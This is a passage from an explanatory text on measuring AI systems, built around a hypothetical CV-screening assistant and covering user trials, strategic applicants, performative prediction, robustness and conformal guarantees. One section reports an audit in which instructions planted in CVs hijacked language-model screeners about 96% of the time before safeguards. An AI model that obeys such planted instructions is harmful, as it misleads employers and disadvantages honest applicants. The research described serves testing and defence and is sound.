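| Next steps in care, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

One of the British groups used GPT-4o, as the German students did, so the choice of model cannot explain the contrast between the students and the British public. The users and the tasks were different, however. Students halfway through a medical degree can recognise a plausible diagnosis. The rheumatology cases they worked on included a rare disease that nobody in the control group identified, which left a lot of room for improvement, while the British scenarios covered common conditions that people could look up.

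The interface may have mattered most. The German students had to paste in the complete case with a prepared prompt, and had to redo it if they left anything out. The kidney doctors did not write to GPT-5 themselves. Both designs removed the step where the British participants had left out symptoms. No trial has varied users, task and interface separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the difference. But a recruiter who presses a button that sends the whole CV is much like the students, while one who types a question from memory is closer to the British participants.

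Even in the rheumatology trial, assistance did harm in one case. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of the students in the assisted group recognised before consulting the model. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% of the students still gave the right answer. Two students kept it because they asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that practising doctors can be misled as well. Its 46 physicians did not know that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on advice they should have rejected. An average can therefore rise while some cases get worse, and an employer would want to know which applicants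 those cases involve.

### Would newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. One could argue that users will benefit because newer models know more and ask better questions. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had caught up with its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

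Three weeks later, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent that model a message typical of a sick person: "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". It replied with a page of advice about fluids and bland food, and a list of warning signs. It asked questions only at the end, including one about major medical conditions. Someone with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection, and who might therefore need hospital care, could easily have stopped reading by then.

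The researchers then tested current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four such cases. In nine of the 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to none, but the models still did not ask the right questions. In further runs of the vomiting case, a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it before the script disclosed that the patient had skipped insulin. Once told this, the models recognised the danger at once. This small test had no human users, but it suggests that models in mid-2026 could still miss a decisive fact that they would have known how to use.

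Better interviewing does seem to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of an assistant on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, like an ordinary chatbot, and the other four drew out more information. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, judged by whether the assistant's five suggestions included the user's diagnosis from a clinician. Only 1,228 people reported such a diagnosis, and clinicians checked 517 of their cases. The improvement came from how the assistant asked questions, since all five versions ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer a leading model.

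This is good evidence that a developer can recover some of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not what people concluded from it or did next, so the study does not show whether users take up correct suggestions. The kidney trial gives reason to doubt that they reliably do, because its doctors failed to use 93 of 178 correct suggestions even though they had a much newer model than the British public had.

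Newer products also make mistakes when tested without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of all emergencies it recommended care that was less urgent than the patient needed. Its advice on borderline cases also often became less urgent when the case mentioned that family or friends were playing down the symptoms. Nobody seems yet to have repeated the British experiment with members of the public and current models, so assisted accuracy may have improved a lot since 2024. A provider that claims this improvement would need evidence from tests with users.

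### Better work with help, worse work without it

All the trials so far measured people while they still had the model. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with a chat interface to GPT-4. Those students did better during practice than students who never had the model, but worse after the researchers took it away. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this harm.

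The practice scores measured how accurately students worked with GPT-4's help, while the unaided scores measured what they had learned. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 was teaching mathematics. The difference may matter less for a recruitment tool, because employers do not buy it to train recruiters. It would matter if recruiters had to check the assistant's verdicts and gradually lost the skill to do so. However, the experiment involved pupils learning something new, so its results may not apply to experienced staff.

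Mukundan and colleagues also point out that a randomised trial supports a claim only about the outcome it measured and the combination of model, people and workflow it tested. A trial showing that generated summaries save doctors time, for example, does not show that the summaries preserve clinical meaning. And if doctors make better diagnoses with a model, that may be partly because they caught its errors, so the result does not justify letting the model work alone.

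The software company could run such a trial by randomly assigning recruiters to work with or without the assistant, on CVs that a separate panel had already judged. It could then compare the accuracy of assisted recruiters with the 92%, and see whether recruiters agree with the panel more often when they have the assistant. To find out whether employers end up with better staff, the company would also have to follow people after they were hired.

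## What is a figure worth when people adapt to the model?

Applicants, like recruiters, react to the assistant. Once they have some idea of what it rewards, they can rewrite their CVs to match and so improve their chances of an interview. They are adaptive users, people who change what they do in response to a system, whether to get help from it, to gain by it or to defeat it. When applicants adapt, the assistant's own release causes the distribution to shift, rather than an outside event such as the new employer or new law in the earlier examples.

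### Applicants learn what the assistant rewards

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with an example from school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home ought to help a school choose whom to admit. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy books nobody will read. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal.

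The paper treats this as a game with two moves. First the developer publishes a classifier f. Then each applicant, who knows f, may replace their true input x with another input x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so an applicant whose true input would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and will switch to the lowest-cost accepted input if its cost is below 2. The developer's score is the share of applicants for whom f's output on x′ matches the correct answer for x, since rewriting a CV does not change the person it describes.

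The strict version of the CV assistant recommended 90 of the 150 suitable applicants in the test and 20 of the 850 unsuitable ones. Suppose applicants learn that certain phrases about leadership help a CV pass, and 240 people the assistant would have rejected add them, 40 of them suitable and 200 unsuitable. If all 240 now pass, the assistant recommends 130 suitable people and 220 unsuitable ones. Accuracy drops from 92% to 76% and precision from 82% to 37%, although recall rises from 60% to 87%. The software and the applicants are the same as before. This is a form of concept shift, because an applicant whose CV contains those phrases is now less likely to be suitable.

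A developer who expects gaming can sometimes allow for it. Suppose the assistant scores CVs out of 100 and invites everyone with at least 70, and any applicant can easily add up to 10 points by rewording. Everyone who started at 60 or more will then pass. If the developer raises the pass mark to 80, only applicants whose original CVs scored at least 70 will pass, though those who started below 80 will have to reword their CVs to do so. This works only if all applicants can add the same number of points. If some can add 10 points and others none, a pass mark of 80 rejects an applicant who scores 75 without rewording, and a pass mark of 70 invites one whose original CV scored only 65.

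Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each possible input has its own price, as with the books, and prove that no efficient method exists for arbitrary costs unless P = NP. They tested the method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of the costs. Keeping the criteria secret is a weaker defence, since they can leak and people can often work them out from who gets accepted.

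### What job applicants have done so far

Recent simulations suggest that rewriting CVs can change a shortlist a great deal. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) took real CVs and job postings from before ChatGPT and had three openly available models rewrite the CVs to suit the postings. The simulations used a simple measure of similarity between CV and posting in place of an employer's screening software. After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places.

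A check against the original CVs flagged between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Removing or replacing that material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five were still missing. So fact-checking would catch the invented experience but not restore the old ranking. A similarity score is cruder than a language model that reads the whole CV, so these numbers may not apply to the assistant.

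The best evidence on real applicants comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers send a written proposal with a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal for coding work addressed the job. Before language models spread, a one-standard-deviation increase in this tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

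Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market may not have lost the signal completely. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some members a button that writes the proposal for them. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed.

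Human employers thus seem to have coped, at least for the first few months, by giving more weight to something harder to fake. A CV assistant can't make that adjustment until somebody changes it. If it learned from 2022 applications that tailored letters come from good workers, it will keep rewarding tailored letters, and the accuracy figure in its instructions for use will still be the one from when that was true.

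People also adapt when they know nothing about the criteria. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them, because they believe an AI values analytical thinking. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach to a task 6.00 out of 7 for analytical thinking, against 5.59 for those who expected a person. The difference is modest, and the belief may be wrong. But the AI Act and several American laws require organisations to disclose AI assessment, so an employer that complies may receive different applications from the ones in the provider's test set.

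### Release can end the distribution that the test measured

Strategic applicants are one example of how predictions can influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions "performative" in *Performative Prediction*. Their main device is the distribution map D(f), which gives the distribution of inputs and correct answers that results from using model f.

The software company tested its assistant, f, on CVs that people had written for the earlier screening by human recruiters, h. The declared 92% is therefore f's accuracy on D(h), the CVs people write when h screens them. An employer who buys the assistant will get f's accuracy on D(f), the CVs people write when f screens them, which nobody can sample until the assistant is in use. Even if the test was honest and careful, D(h) may disappear as the product spreads. A small pilot helps only partly, since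 applicants have little reason to study a tool that two employers use.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this goes beyond Goodhart's law, partly because a prediction can change the outcome as well as the input. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, the rate itself makes default more likely.

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to hiring. Suppose 70% of new staff with a certain qualification do well in the job, and a model correctly forecasts 70%. Managers see the forecast and give these people better projects, which adds one percentage point to their success rate for every four points the forecast is above 50%. Now 75% do well, so the forecast is too low. The provider retrains the model to forecast 75%, the success rate rises to 76.25%, and after a few more rounds both settle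 at about 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

A stable forecast does not always have the lowest error. In this example, a forecast of 90% would give the lowest squared error, even though only 80% of these people would then do well. The coin example also has a mirror-image group, whose success rate would fall from 30% to 20%. The system would reduce its error by making both groups more predictable, which in the second group means making more people fail. A provider that reported only the error would appear to have improved its product.

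How far the distribution moves depends on its sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues write this as ε and use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, write it as L and use the total variation distance from the section on changing inputs:

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g)

Here d(f, g) measures how different the two models are. By the earlier limit on the damage from a shift, the assistant's error rates on D(f) and D(h) can differ by at most L × d(f, h). With L = 0.5 and d(f, h) = 0.2, for example, the 92% could become anything from 82% to 100%. If L is close to zero, the figure from before release stays almost the same.

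Nobody can measure L from a test set, but we can say what makes it large. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on a borrower's chance of default, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any credit score. In their strategic-applicant example, people change their inputs in inverse proportion to the cost of changing them, so halving the cost doubles the change. Language models have made rewriting a CV much easier, so L for CV screening has probably risen in recent years. A figure based on older applications may have become less reliable for that reason alone.

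Providers usually respond to such shifts by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the distribution reacts weakly enough to the model. In the hiring forecast, each correction is a quarter the size of the one before, so the corrections shrink toward zero. A stronger reaction can prevent this. Suppose a screener rewards a certificate until so many people falsely claim to have it that the claim is uninformative. The provider retrains the screener to ignore certificates, and people stop claiming to have one. The certificate then becomes informative again, so the next retraining makes the screener reward it again.

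*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a broader result for online learning methods, which update after each new case. Any such method converges to performative stability, whatever the distribution map, if its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. With the certificate, where no single version is stable, that would have to mean a stable mixture of versions. None of this guarantees high accuracy. A stable model is only the best available for the data it brings about, and when everyone has polished their CVs, the best available may be well below 92%. Statistical guarantees also need extra assumptions that bound or describe people's reactions in advance, as *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) show.

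### Robust in what respect, and against what?

A robustness figure declared beside the company's accuracy figure may not cover all this. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is about errors, faults and feedback loops, and paragraph 5 is about unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An applicant who rewords a truthful CV fits neither paragraph well, because rewording is hardly a fault and is hard to call an attack. A provider could test for everything the two paragraphs name and never test for what applicants are most likely to do. The duty in Article 13 to state foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy may fit this case better.

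Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An existing technical report on neural networks describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. Tamponi and colleagues argue that an assessor first has to specify, for a particular setting of use, which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and how large a drop is tolerable.

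Two programs use similar neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both sets of developers could call the result robustness, but a hospital would learn little about deliberate attacks from the second result, or about unfamiliar images from the first.

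Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to more detailed ones for each field. They also want a shared, regularly updated collection of tests to which providers can contribute. These would give a company selling recruitment software more detailed guidance than a general standard does. But writing standards for every field would take years, and providers might contribute the tests that their own products pass.

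Chen and Xiao (2026) specify unusually carefully how they varied the CVs in their screening study, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's CV with the same qualifications: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the sort of layout errors that arise when software extracts text from a file. Small open models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

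The best of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of the pairs where one was stronger, but 29.6% of its pairwise decisions changed when the presentation did. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that rate ranged from 25.2% for changes in wordiness to 47.2% for layout errors, with 38.0% for paragraphs and 40.4% for AI polish. A provider that declared a figure for robustness to changes in presentation could honestly report either 25.2% or 47.2%.

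Not every changed decision harms someone, because about a fifth of the original pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, and a change from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a changed decision. Large current models may also change fewer decisions. Stability is worth little by itself, since a screener that rejected everyone would be perfectly stable. Two simple keyword methods changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, but gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

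### One try or a hundred

A robustness figure against deliberate attack depends on how often the attacker may try. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5%, a single try fails 99.5% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). After 1,000 tries, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded.

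Real tries are seldom independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance that later tries succeed. The table shows four cases, each with a 0.5% chance of success on the first try.

| How the tries are related | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| One target in 200 always gives way, the others never do | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One target in 20 gives way on 10% of tries, the others never do | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5% |
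| The attacker learns, and the chance doubles after every 20 tries | 0.5% | 4.9% | 96% |

In the second and third cases, repetition mostly finds the same weaknesses again, so the total success rate levels off at the share of targets that are vulnerable. In the last case, the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Tests that repeat a fixed list of attacks don't measure this learning, so they overstate the model's security if real attackers learn. If the attacker doesn't learn and each try has a 0.5% chance of success on its own, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is at most 50%, however the tries depend on each other. A single-try figure of 0.5% is therefore compatible with anything from 0.5% to 50% after 100 tries, and with more if the attacker learns.

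Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four language models as CV screeners. They found that safeguards in the surrounding system could cut the success rate of instructions planted in CVs from about 96% to below 6%. The improvement is large, but employers receive many CVs. If 20 applicants tried, each with an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. In practice, the same model and safeguards would screen all 20 CVs, and applicants share advice that works, so successes would probably come in clusters.

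If a provider declares resistance to attack as a single percentage without the number of tries, an employer cannot tell how much protection it is buying. The provider should therefore give the attack success rate after, say, one, ten and 100 tries, and state whether the attackers could adjust their methods between tries.

### Proof for one kind of change

Certified robustness avoids the counting problem. The developer proves that no change within a defined class can alter the verdict, rather than trying many changes and reporting how many succeed. For an input x with verdict f(x), this means proving that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x. Tamponi and colleagues mention a version for text by La Malfa and colleagues, who consider word substitutions and look for the maximal safe radius, the largest distance within which no substitution changes the prediction.

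Suppose a CV has 300 words and the class of changes lets an applicant replace any word with one of five listed synonyms. There are 1,500 ways to replace one word, about 1.1 million ways to replace two, and about 557 million ways to replace three. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so a proof has to bound the effect of all of them at once. If the CV scores 81, the pass mark is 70, and the developer can prove that no substitution lowers the score by more than 4 points, then two substitutions leave at least 73 and cannot make the CV fail. Three might lower the score to 69, which would fail, but they might also do no harm, since the bound covers the worst case.

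An attacker limited to two substitutions could try a million times and never succeed. The company could then report certified accuracy, the share of test CVs for which the verdict is both correct and provably stable. A certified accuracy of 70% would be lower than the 92%, but it would guarantee that the assistant gets at least 70% of those 1,000 CVs right whichever two words each applicant replaced. The definition has to include correctness because a certificate shows only that a verdict will not change, and a wrong verdict can also be stable.

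Tamponi and colleagues point out that such proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. The main restriction here is the class of changes, which excludes a third substitution and any synonym that was not on the list. Even the listed synonyms may not be harmless, since replacing "helped" with "led" can turn a true sentence into a false one. An applicant who asks a language model to rewrite the whole CV changes far more than two words, so the certificate does not cover the rewritten CV.

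## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

A robustness certificate covers one CV and one class of changes, whereas conformal prediction guarantees how often a system's output will include the right answer across many cases. To get this guarantee, the developer lets the system return several answers when it is unsure, and uses labelled cases to decide how unsure it must be before it does so. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model that can attach some kind of confidence to its answers.

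### From 99 labelled cases to a threshold

Suppose an employer has five vacancies and receives applications that don't say which one they are for. The software company adds a feature that matches each application to a vacancy. For every application, the assistant gives each of the five vacancies a confidence, and the five confidences add up to 1. The company also has 99 applications that it never used to build or adjust the assistant, and a panel of recruiters has decided the correct vacancy for each. These 99 cases are the calibration set. The company wants an error rate of 10%, and proceeds as follows:

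1. For each calibration case, it takes the assistant's confidence in the correct vacancy and subtracts it from 1. The result is the case's score, which is high when the assistant gave the right answer little confidence.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For each new application, the assistant scores all five vacancies in the same way and returns every one that scores 0.85 or less, which means every vacancy with a confidence of at least 0.15.

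If the assistant gives five vacancies confidences of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 for a new applicant, it returns the first two. If it gives one vacancy 0.93, it returns only that one. The answers it returns are the prediction set, and coverage is the share of cases in which that set contains the right answer.

### Why the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time

The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same pool of applications satisfy this assumption.

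The new case also has a score, although nobody can calculate it until someone decides the correct vacancy. If this score is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores and there are no ties, exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The prediction set contains the correct vacancy when the new score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are below the new one, which puts it among the 90 smallest of the 100. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100.

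For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

Coverage is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. With eight calibration cases and a 10% error rate, k would be 9, but there are only eight scores. The assistant then has to return all five vacancies every time, which guarantees that the right one is included but doesn't narrow the choice.

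The argument does not depend on how good the model is or what the applications look like. If the confidences were random noise, 90% of the sets would still contain the right vacancy, but the sets would be large and the employer would learn nothing about the applicant from them.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. The software company has only one calibration set of 99 cases. Once the company has fixed the threshold at 0.85, the assistant's coverage on future applications is a fixed number, which may be higher or lower than 90%.

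Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of that coverage, a result derived by Vladimir Vovk. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the distribution is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 cases and a 10% error rate, this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If many companies followed the same steps correctly, each with its own 99 cases, nearly half would end up with coverage below 90%, and about 6% with coverage below 85%.

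More calibration cases reduce this variation. With 1,000, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 sufficient for most purposes. The software company has 1,000 labelled CVs, but if it uses them all for calibration, it has none left for checking the result.

### The error rate is chosen, not measured

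An accuracy figure measures how often the assistant was right when it had to give one answer. In conformal prediction, the assistant gives a set of answers, and the company chooses beforehand how often the set may miss the right one. A weak assistant meets that error rate by giving larger sets, so the coverage figure, which is how often the sets contain the right answer, can't show whether the assistant is good.

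The assistant is 92% accurate on the invite-or-reject verdicts. Suppose the company wants 95% coverage, with prediction sets that can contain "invite", "do not invite" or both. The assistant is wrong about eight CVs in 100, so it has to return both verdicts for at least three of those eight. If its confidence identified its mistakes perfectly, it would return both verdicts for only 3% of CVs. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, it would have to return both for 37.5% of all CVs to include three-eighths of its mistakes.

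The company could truthfully declare 95% coverage for either version. But in the version with uninformative confidence, the other 62.5% of CVs get a single verdict, and 8% of those verdicts are wrong, the same error rate as before. The company reaches its target only by leaving more than a third of the CVs to the recruiter. An employer would need to know how often the assistant gives a single verdict and how often that verdict is right.

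The same arithmetic applies when a system may decline to answer. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate between a language model and its user, which can release an answer, withhold it or pass the case on. The developer calibrates the gate to keep the expected loss from bad released answers below a chosen limit. This expected loss is an average over all cases, including those in which the gate releases nothing. If the loss is 1 for a wrong released answer and 0 otherwise, the limit is 5% and the gate releases half of the answers, up to 10% of the released answers can be wrong.

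### Sets of answers from language models

Multiple-choice questions suit the method because there are only a few possible answers and the model can give a confidence for each. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested it with Meta's LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from the MMLU test, aiming for 90% coverage. They calibrated on half of each subject's questions and tested on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Average coverage was close to the target in every subject. Prediction sets were larger in formal logic and college chemistry, where the model was weak, than in marketing. When a set held only one answer, that answer was right more often than the model's top answer was across all questions.

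The researchers also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability. When they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was only about 83%. Coverage stayed closer to 90% between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

A user who wants one answer still has to choose from the set. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) has the model choose instead, by asking it the question again with only the options in the set. If C and D are left, the model chooses between those two. This may improve its answers, but the coverage guarantee applies to the set, not to the final choice.

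Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible career summary and score each one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead have the model write one candidate after another. The procedure discards a candidate if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable text is high enough, or after a maximum number of attempts. The developer calibrates the quality, similarity and stopping thresholds on prompts for which it can tell acceptable texts from unacceptable ones.

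This guarantee also allows for the chance that the calibration set is unrepresentative. The developer chooses two error rates, for example 10% and 5%. With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration set, at least 90% of future prediction sets will then contain an acceptable text. Sometimes no combination of thresholds passes the statistical test, and the developer has to give up the task or use a trivial output.

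The developer supplies the rule for what counts as acceptable, which Quach and colleagues call an admission function. Their function for chest X-ray reports extracts the findings from each generated report and compares them with an expert radiologist's. In their illustration, the model writes two reports that mention problems that aren't in the X-ray, and then a third that is correct. The guarantee is that a set contains a report like the third, but it doesn't identify which report that is. This would have been little help to the participants in the British medical experiment, who usually had a correct suggestion on the screen but were hardly better than chance at picking it out. Quach and colleagues partly address this by also marking individual sentences that are likely to be correct, with a separate guarantee for those sentences.

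### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single text instead of a set. It relies on the fact that a vaguer statement is harder to get wrong. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is less specific but also true. It can be read as the set of all more specific statements that imply it, one for each farm and town in the state, and it is true exactly when that set includes the statement naming his real birthplace. A developer can therefore use conformal prediction to make a model's answers less specific until they are true at a chosen rate.

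In practice, the method makes an answer less specific by deleting claims from it. The model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims, and each claim gets a score. The scoring method that worked best has the model write five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them support the claim. Suppose the CV assistant's summary of one calibration CV contains these five claims:

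| Claim in the summary | Other answers that support it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as a nurse for six years | 5 | Yes |
| Has a driving licence | 4 | Yes |
| Managed a ward | 3 | No |
| Speaks Polish | 2 | Yes |
| Trained in Leeds | 1 | No |

To remove both false claims, the assistant has to delete every claim with a score of 3 or less, including the one about the applicant's Polish. The company finds the threshold needed to remove all false claims from each of 99 calibration summaries, with a little random noise to break ties, and uses the 90th smallest. By the same argument about ranks, a new summary has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after the deletions. This is stricter than a promise that 90% of claims are true, since one false claim makes the whole summary a failure.

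Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with biographies of people from the FActScore benchmark, search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, and problems from the MATH benchmark. Before filtering, only about a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 points on both search queries and mathematics, where the method removed a quarter and a tenth of the claims respectively. When they repeatedly split their data in half, the measured factuality had a standard deviation of about nine points across splits, partly because each threshold came from only 25 answers.

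An answer can be correct but unfinished after the filter deletes part of it. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got one of them wrong. The filter removed the incorrect step, so the user received a correct expression with that power still to be worked out. In another case, the filter removed every claim from an athlete's biography, and the user was told to try a search engine.

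### Who decides that a claim is true?

The guarantee covers claims that somebody has labelled as true, so it is only as reliable as the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in the labels that paid crowd workers produced for earlier studies. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the first two as true. Under that rule, a CV summary could call every applicant "an impressive communicator" and the claim would never count as an error.

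Another weak point is the step after filtering, in which a language model joins the remaining claims into readable prose. The proof assumes that the model neither adds nor removes claims. GPT-4 was instructed to use only the claims it received, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that it did.

The method also does nothing about omissions. A summary that leaves out a two-year gap in employment can pass as entirely true, and deleting claims can only make omissions more common. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use the same mathematics to limit omissions. Their method scores each sentence of a document for importance and keeps those above a calibrated threshold, so that the summary contains, say, at least 80% of the important sentences with a probability of at least 90%. An expert or a language model still has to label the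 important sentences in the calibration documents, and readers may disagree about which those are. Kuwahara and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an administrator who want different things from the same clinical notes, and suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each. An employer that cares about gaps and one that doesn't could do the same with CVs. The guarantee covers only sentences copied word for word, so if a model rewrites them to read more smoothly, it may drop something.

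### True but empty

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of deleting claims. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The CV assistant does something similar when it fetches an application from the employer's database. To study the filter separately from the search, the researchers assumed a perfect search, so every question came with enough material to answer it.

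They used the same three kinds of task as Mohri and Hashimoto, on a much larger scale. For the main experiments, they took 601 people and their Wikipedia pages from FActScore, 1,050 problems from MATH and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions. They compared 13 openly available models from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano to split the answers into claims and label which were true, and checked its labels against human ones.

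The usual measure of success, empirical factuality, is the share of filtered answers with no false claims. An empty answer has no claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore add four metrics. The table applies all five to an invented set of 100 filtered CV summaries, of which 40 are empty, 50 contain only true claims and 10 contain a false claim. Before filtering, 80 of the summaries had enough correct information to answer the recruiter's question, and 32 of those 80 still do after filtering.

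| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Summaries with no false claim, including empty ones | 90% |
| Non-empty rate | Summaries with at least one claim left | 60% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty summaries with no false claim | 83% |
| Sufficient correctness | Summaries with enough correct information to answer the question | 32% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among summaries that had enough before filtering | 40% |

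A provider could declare this system "90% factual", although it answers fewer than a third of recruiters' questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem at high target levels, where the filter met its target partly by returning empty or vacuous answers and kept few of the true claims with every scoring method they used.

Better scoring helped somewhat. The scoring models did better when they were given the reference material, when they gave a number instead of a yes or no, and when the researchers averaged several responses. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring, and in the Qwen3 family they were worse. Small specialised models that judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as the general-purpose models. The paper reports that they use over 100 times less computation, although its own estimates for the best of them and gpt-oss-20b differ by a factor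 of about 29. Either saving makes it practical for a provider to check every claim.

### When the calibration cases no longer match

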